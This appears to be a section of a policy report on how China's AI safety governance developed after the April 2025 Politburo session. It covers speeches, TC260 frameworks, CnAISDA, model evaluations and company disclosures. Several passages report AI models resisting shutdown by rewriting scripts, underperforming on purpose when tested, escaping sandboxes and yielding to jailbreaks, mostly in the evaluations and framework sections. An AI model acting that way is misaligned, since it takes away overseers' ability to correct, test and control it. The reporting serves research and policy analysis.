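Wagner and Zhou judged that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They were unsure whether it would speed up technical standards, because the agencies that write them already had detailed workplans. A closer precedent than the ones they cited was the Politburo's study session on building "a safer China" on 28 February 2025, two months before the AI session. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the February session placed AI risks under public security, alongside natural disasters, food safety and cybersecurity.

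More recent accounts add an argument about what "safety" means in practice. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, reports that people close to China's regulators described safety as security and control of information. The labs he met generally treated it as compliance, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. These are impressions from private conversations, but those conversations brought him closer to the people who would have to act than reading official texts would.

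Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the stronger language on safety to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, leaders could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier and competing for foreign users, China gains from showing that it shares foreign concerns. This may be the most useful version of the sceptical view, because it explains the increase in safety talk without assuming that China's leaders are more afraid. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

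### The reply

Singer, Elmgren and Guest accept much of this. They write that the government's backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", and they call the association a passport to important conversations. They disagree with the sceptics about what happens next. To represent China credibly abroad, the government needed people whom foreign scientists respect, and many of those people are sincerely worried about catastrophe. Official backing raises their standing, which they can use at home as advisers to ministries or heads of institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest therefore expect the association to have its effect almost entirely through its members.

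The Shanghai session of July 2025 is a modest example. CnAISDA, a body created for foreign talks, secured a prominent place at a state-backed conference in China. An NDRC official appeared on the platform, and the head of a ministry think tank talked about weapons of mass destruction. The session might not have happened without CnAISDA. But the conference is a diplomatic showcase, and Yao and Xue already had plenty of standing before 2025, so it's hard to say how much the association added.

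Triolo has since become more hopeful. After the 2026 conference he argued that the question of where China's AI safety institute was "may have been the wrong one all along", since Beijing usually governs strategic technologies through overlapping institutions, as it does with semiconductors. On this view, the lack of a central staff is weak evidence of how serious the government is. But the network's authority is still unclear. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the most capable evaluator in the network, can demand access to companies' models before release.

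### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides agree that diplomacy was a large part of the motive, so more speeches and conference sessions, which either view predicts, will not settle much. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed to judge the question by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at that July's Shanghai conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was lukewarm. Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, much as he had the year before, and the conference issued an action plan that made detailed safety proposals but named no government body to carry them out. Singer and colleagues concluded in a later article that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

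A second test is whether CnAISDA stayed active as the diplomatic reward shrank. At the summit where it debuted, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. CnAISDA was still holding meetings on frontier risk in July 2026, when a body that existed only to talk to the Americans might have become inactive. But an American retreat also leaves a gap in global leadership for China to fill, so a purely diplomatic association would have had reason to continue too.

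The three authors say that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be a stronger sign of the leadership's concern. Such a role would be easy to recognise, because it would come with a budget, permanent evaluators and the right to examine a model before its release. The most convincing sign would be a decision that set back a leading Chinese developer, such as delaying a release after a model failed a test for biological misuse or loss of control. Even then, the stated reason would matter. When reports in July 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the motive could be genuine concern about how the systems behave or a wish to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

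## What followed the 2025 session in official language, rules and testing

Several developments that people link to the April 2025 session happened before it, so it can't have caused them. The IDAIS meetings began in October 2023, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, and CnAISDA launched in February 2025. China's first AI safety framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", came out in September 2024. Any effect the session had should show up afterwards in how leaders talk about AI, what the rules require, what evaluators test for and how companies release their models.

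### What leaders have said since

The session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response has become a stock phrase. Xi used it again on 30 January 2026, at the Politburo's 24th study session, on future industries. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, a CnAISDA member institution. Yu briefed the Politburo on industrial policy, but six months earlier had warned a Shanghai audience about AI and weapons of mass destruction. The readout has only a few words on risk, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates as a call for officials to "guard against related risks".

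The party journal *Qiushi* published Xi's speech on 1 June, according to CGTN (2026). In the full Chinese text, which Northwest A&F University reposted, Xi asks for the same three systems and tells officials to prepare for new risks, starting with 技术失控, technology getting out of control. The speech covers more than AI. The priorities in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), an English translation, include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. The January readout left out the reference to loss of control. The April 2025 readout could have left out a similar one, so the absence of the phrase there is weaker evidence than it seems.

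On 17 July 2026 Xi appeared in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In the official English version of his speech, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he promises to keep AI "always under human control" and, near the end, calls for efforts to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Premier Li Qiang had made the point about human control at the same conference a year earlier. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, called the second phrase Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu noted that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it as a formality, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. Still, Xi ended the passage on risk by warning against "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

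Arcesati doubts that by "control" Xi means what alignment researchers mean, which is making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The word is as ambiguous in his speech as it was in the April 2025 readout. An essay in the party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broader idea, preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati sees one clue to the contrary in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which could reflect a concern about flaws in the models themselves.

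The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published two months later by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, partly supports that reading. It also has a category of "inherent" risks, which includes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. Alignment researchers would recognise all of these problems. But the framework shows how a committee of specialists used the word after the speech, and it doesn't establish what Xi meant by it.

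The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, has very different worries. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises an essay he published in September in a CAC magazine. Chen warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours, that AI made cyberattacks cheaper, that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect secrets, and that Chinese users were feeding sensitive data to foreign AI products. In this account, almost every danger comes from people using AI against China, and none from a system that escapes its operators. Yet Chen proposed a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, so officials can evidently use the vocabulary of April 2025 for counter-espionage as well as for frontier risk.

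The government has become more specific about one kind of misuse. A white paper from late 2025 appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* cautions that the government may simply have wanted to advertise its leadership of an international workshop on the subject.

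### What the rules require

| Document | Date | Legal force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework 1.0 | September 2024 | guidance | future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| Safety framework 2.0 | September 2025 | guidance | adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | guidelines, with no reported penalties | lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk |
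| Safety framework 3.0 | September 2026 | guidance | adds self-improving AI and cases of models resisting shutdown |
| General AI law | in preparation | would be binding | not settled |

TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body, writes the frameworks under the CAC's guidance. The frameworks aren't law, so regulators can't fine companies for ignoring them. But in a broadcast interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the third version a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, which gives companies a reason to read it.

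The frameworks have become steadily more concrete about frontier risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the loss-of-control scenario back to the first version. According to a later commentary on the CAC's website, the principle added in 2025 was meant for risks to human survival. In the third version, TC260 cites reports that models have already rewritten or disabled shutdown scripts, performed badly on purpose when they noticed a test, and broken out of test environments to hack real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and calls for research towards shared norms on catastrophic risks. In the same paragraph, it calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

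These texts suggest that specialists and Xi influenced each other. Specialists put loss of control in a CAC-backed document almost two years before Xi publicly mentioned it in connection with AI. They later copied him in the third framework, where one principle repeats his July sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control nearly word for word. That sentence expands the formula from the April 2025 session, so a standards committee now uses language from that session.

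The 2025 session may also have prompted some practical work. Five months later, in September 2025, TC260 released guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks. The newsletter also notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new AI clause creates no new duties for developers.

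The May 2026 guidelines cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports no requirement to test for catastrophic risks before release. It adds that Chinese standards let developers choose whether to commission outside safety assessments.

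No binding rule seems to fill this gap. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, cites an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan. She said that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Regulators have been stricter about other matters. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by labelling of AI-generated content and by rules for particular sectors.

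A general AI law could change this. In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) noted that China intended to speed up legislation, and in August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that research on a broader law was accelerating. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that by the start of December officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Kendra Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish, but so far the government has announced only plans.

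### What the evaluators have found

CAICT has the most regular testing programme. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The tests covered how safely models handle coding, so the ratings are less relevant to catastrophic risk than they sound. CAICT anonymises most of its results, which makes them less useful to customers and outside researchers.

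CAICT's other work shows how broad *anquan* is in practice. CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of "content security risk". For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. Ding highlights tests of smartphone AI, security agents and the degree of autonomy in AI coding. The coding test could be relevant to loss of control, but none of them measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

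The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluate models. Singer and colleagues found that tests by these two institutions and CAICT checked for outputs ranging from content that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. The Shanghai laboratory has since gained some influence over standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards group with vice-chairs from CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he urged members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore international recognition of test results.

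Another Shanghai safety lab, with ties to Fudan University, tested five leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Thorbecke reports that the lab found the basic building blocks of loss of control already present and measurable.

The most detailed published test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The testers used the model through its public interface, with and without added guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the study and agreed on payment with Concordia AI in advance, but had no power to revise or veto the findings.

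The model's dangerous capabilities were below the state of the art in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and it might make laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without training. It showed little ability to copy or improve itself.

The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to its defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails.

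The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model would act in real use, because the testers often saw signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated, particularly on this benchmark. The report came out on 26 November, more than three months after the version it describes if "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, as it appears to. It was published too late to inform a decision about releasing that version, but it can inform DeepSeek's next release.

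### What companies do

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, China Daily noted in its coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such commitments also began before the Politburo session, since Concordia AI covered them in its newsletter for January to March 2025.

There is little evidence that companies keep such promises. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and for 22 of those the result came after launch. This is a poor record of disclosure, but it doesn't directly measure compliance, because companies may test in private and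 the count includes several years before the commitments existed.

Several Chinese AI companies became noticeably more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Some of these steps had a commercial downside, since many users find a weaker or closed model less attractive. Thorbecke sees pressure from home as well as from debates abroad, but no known order from Beijing required these steps.

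Chinese companies still release powerful open-weight models. Z.ai admitted that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Openness has also helped defenders. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used an earlier GLM model to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American models got in the way. Xi encouraged open source in his July speech, and when China introduced export controls on AI that autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them in its October posts as "not the end of open weight". In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

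### Why the change came

Lu's explanation that safety became a practical matter once Chinese models neared the frontier fits the companies' behaviour well. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A company with such a model has reason to test its cyber capabilities, and customers and governments abroad will ask about them.

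Fear of American models probably explains more of the government's urgency. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) attributes Beijing's new view of the dangers to the hacking ability of the best systems, and Chen's essay named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure. But this fear came too late to have started the shift. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described Mythos as very recent. By then TC260 had issued two frameworks that covered loss of control, and Xi had raised that risk with the Politburo.

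The same speaker thought AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda largely because of the technology itself, and partly because groups inside China had raised the issue and had some success with leaders. On this view, the scientists played a secondary part. The speaker added that the government was still undecided about the subject.

Diplomacy affected what Beijing said in public. Xi's Shanghai speech came with 5,000 training places for developing countries and the launch of WAICO. The Chinese readout of his November meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen had a single line on AI safety, which included the phrase "always under human control". TC260 has published a version of its framework every September, so the release of the third version ten days before an earlier meeting between the two presidents is weak evidence of diplomatic timing. Diplomacy explains the January speech least convincingly,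 because Xi was addressing the Politburo behind closed doors and the party didn't print his remark about loss of control for another four months.

None of these pressures has persuaded Beijing to slow down. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September China dismissed calls from American researchers and companies for a slower pace, even as Chen published his warnings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy told AFP that China feared "security" would become a tool for restricting its technology. Washington wasn't willing to slow down either, since Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead. But Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described a difference that goes beyond rivalry, with Beijing seeing AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and ultimately manageable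 through regulation.
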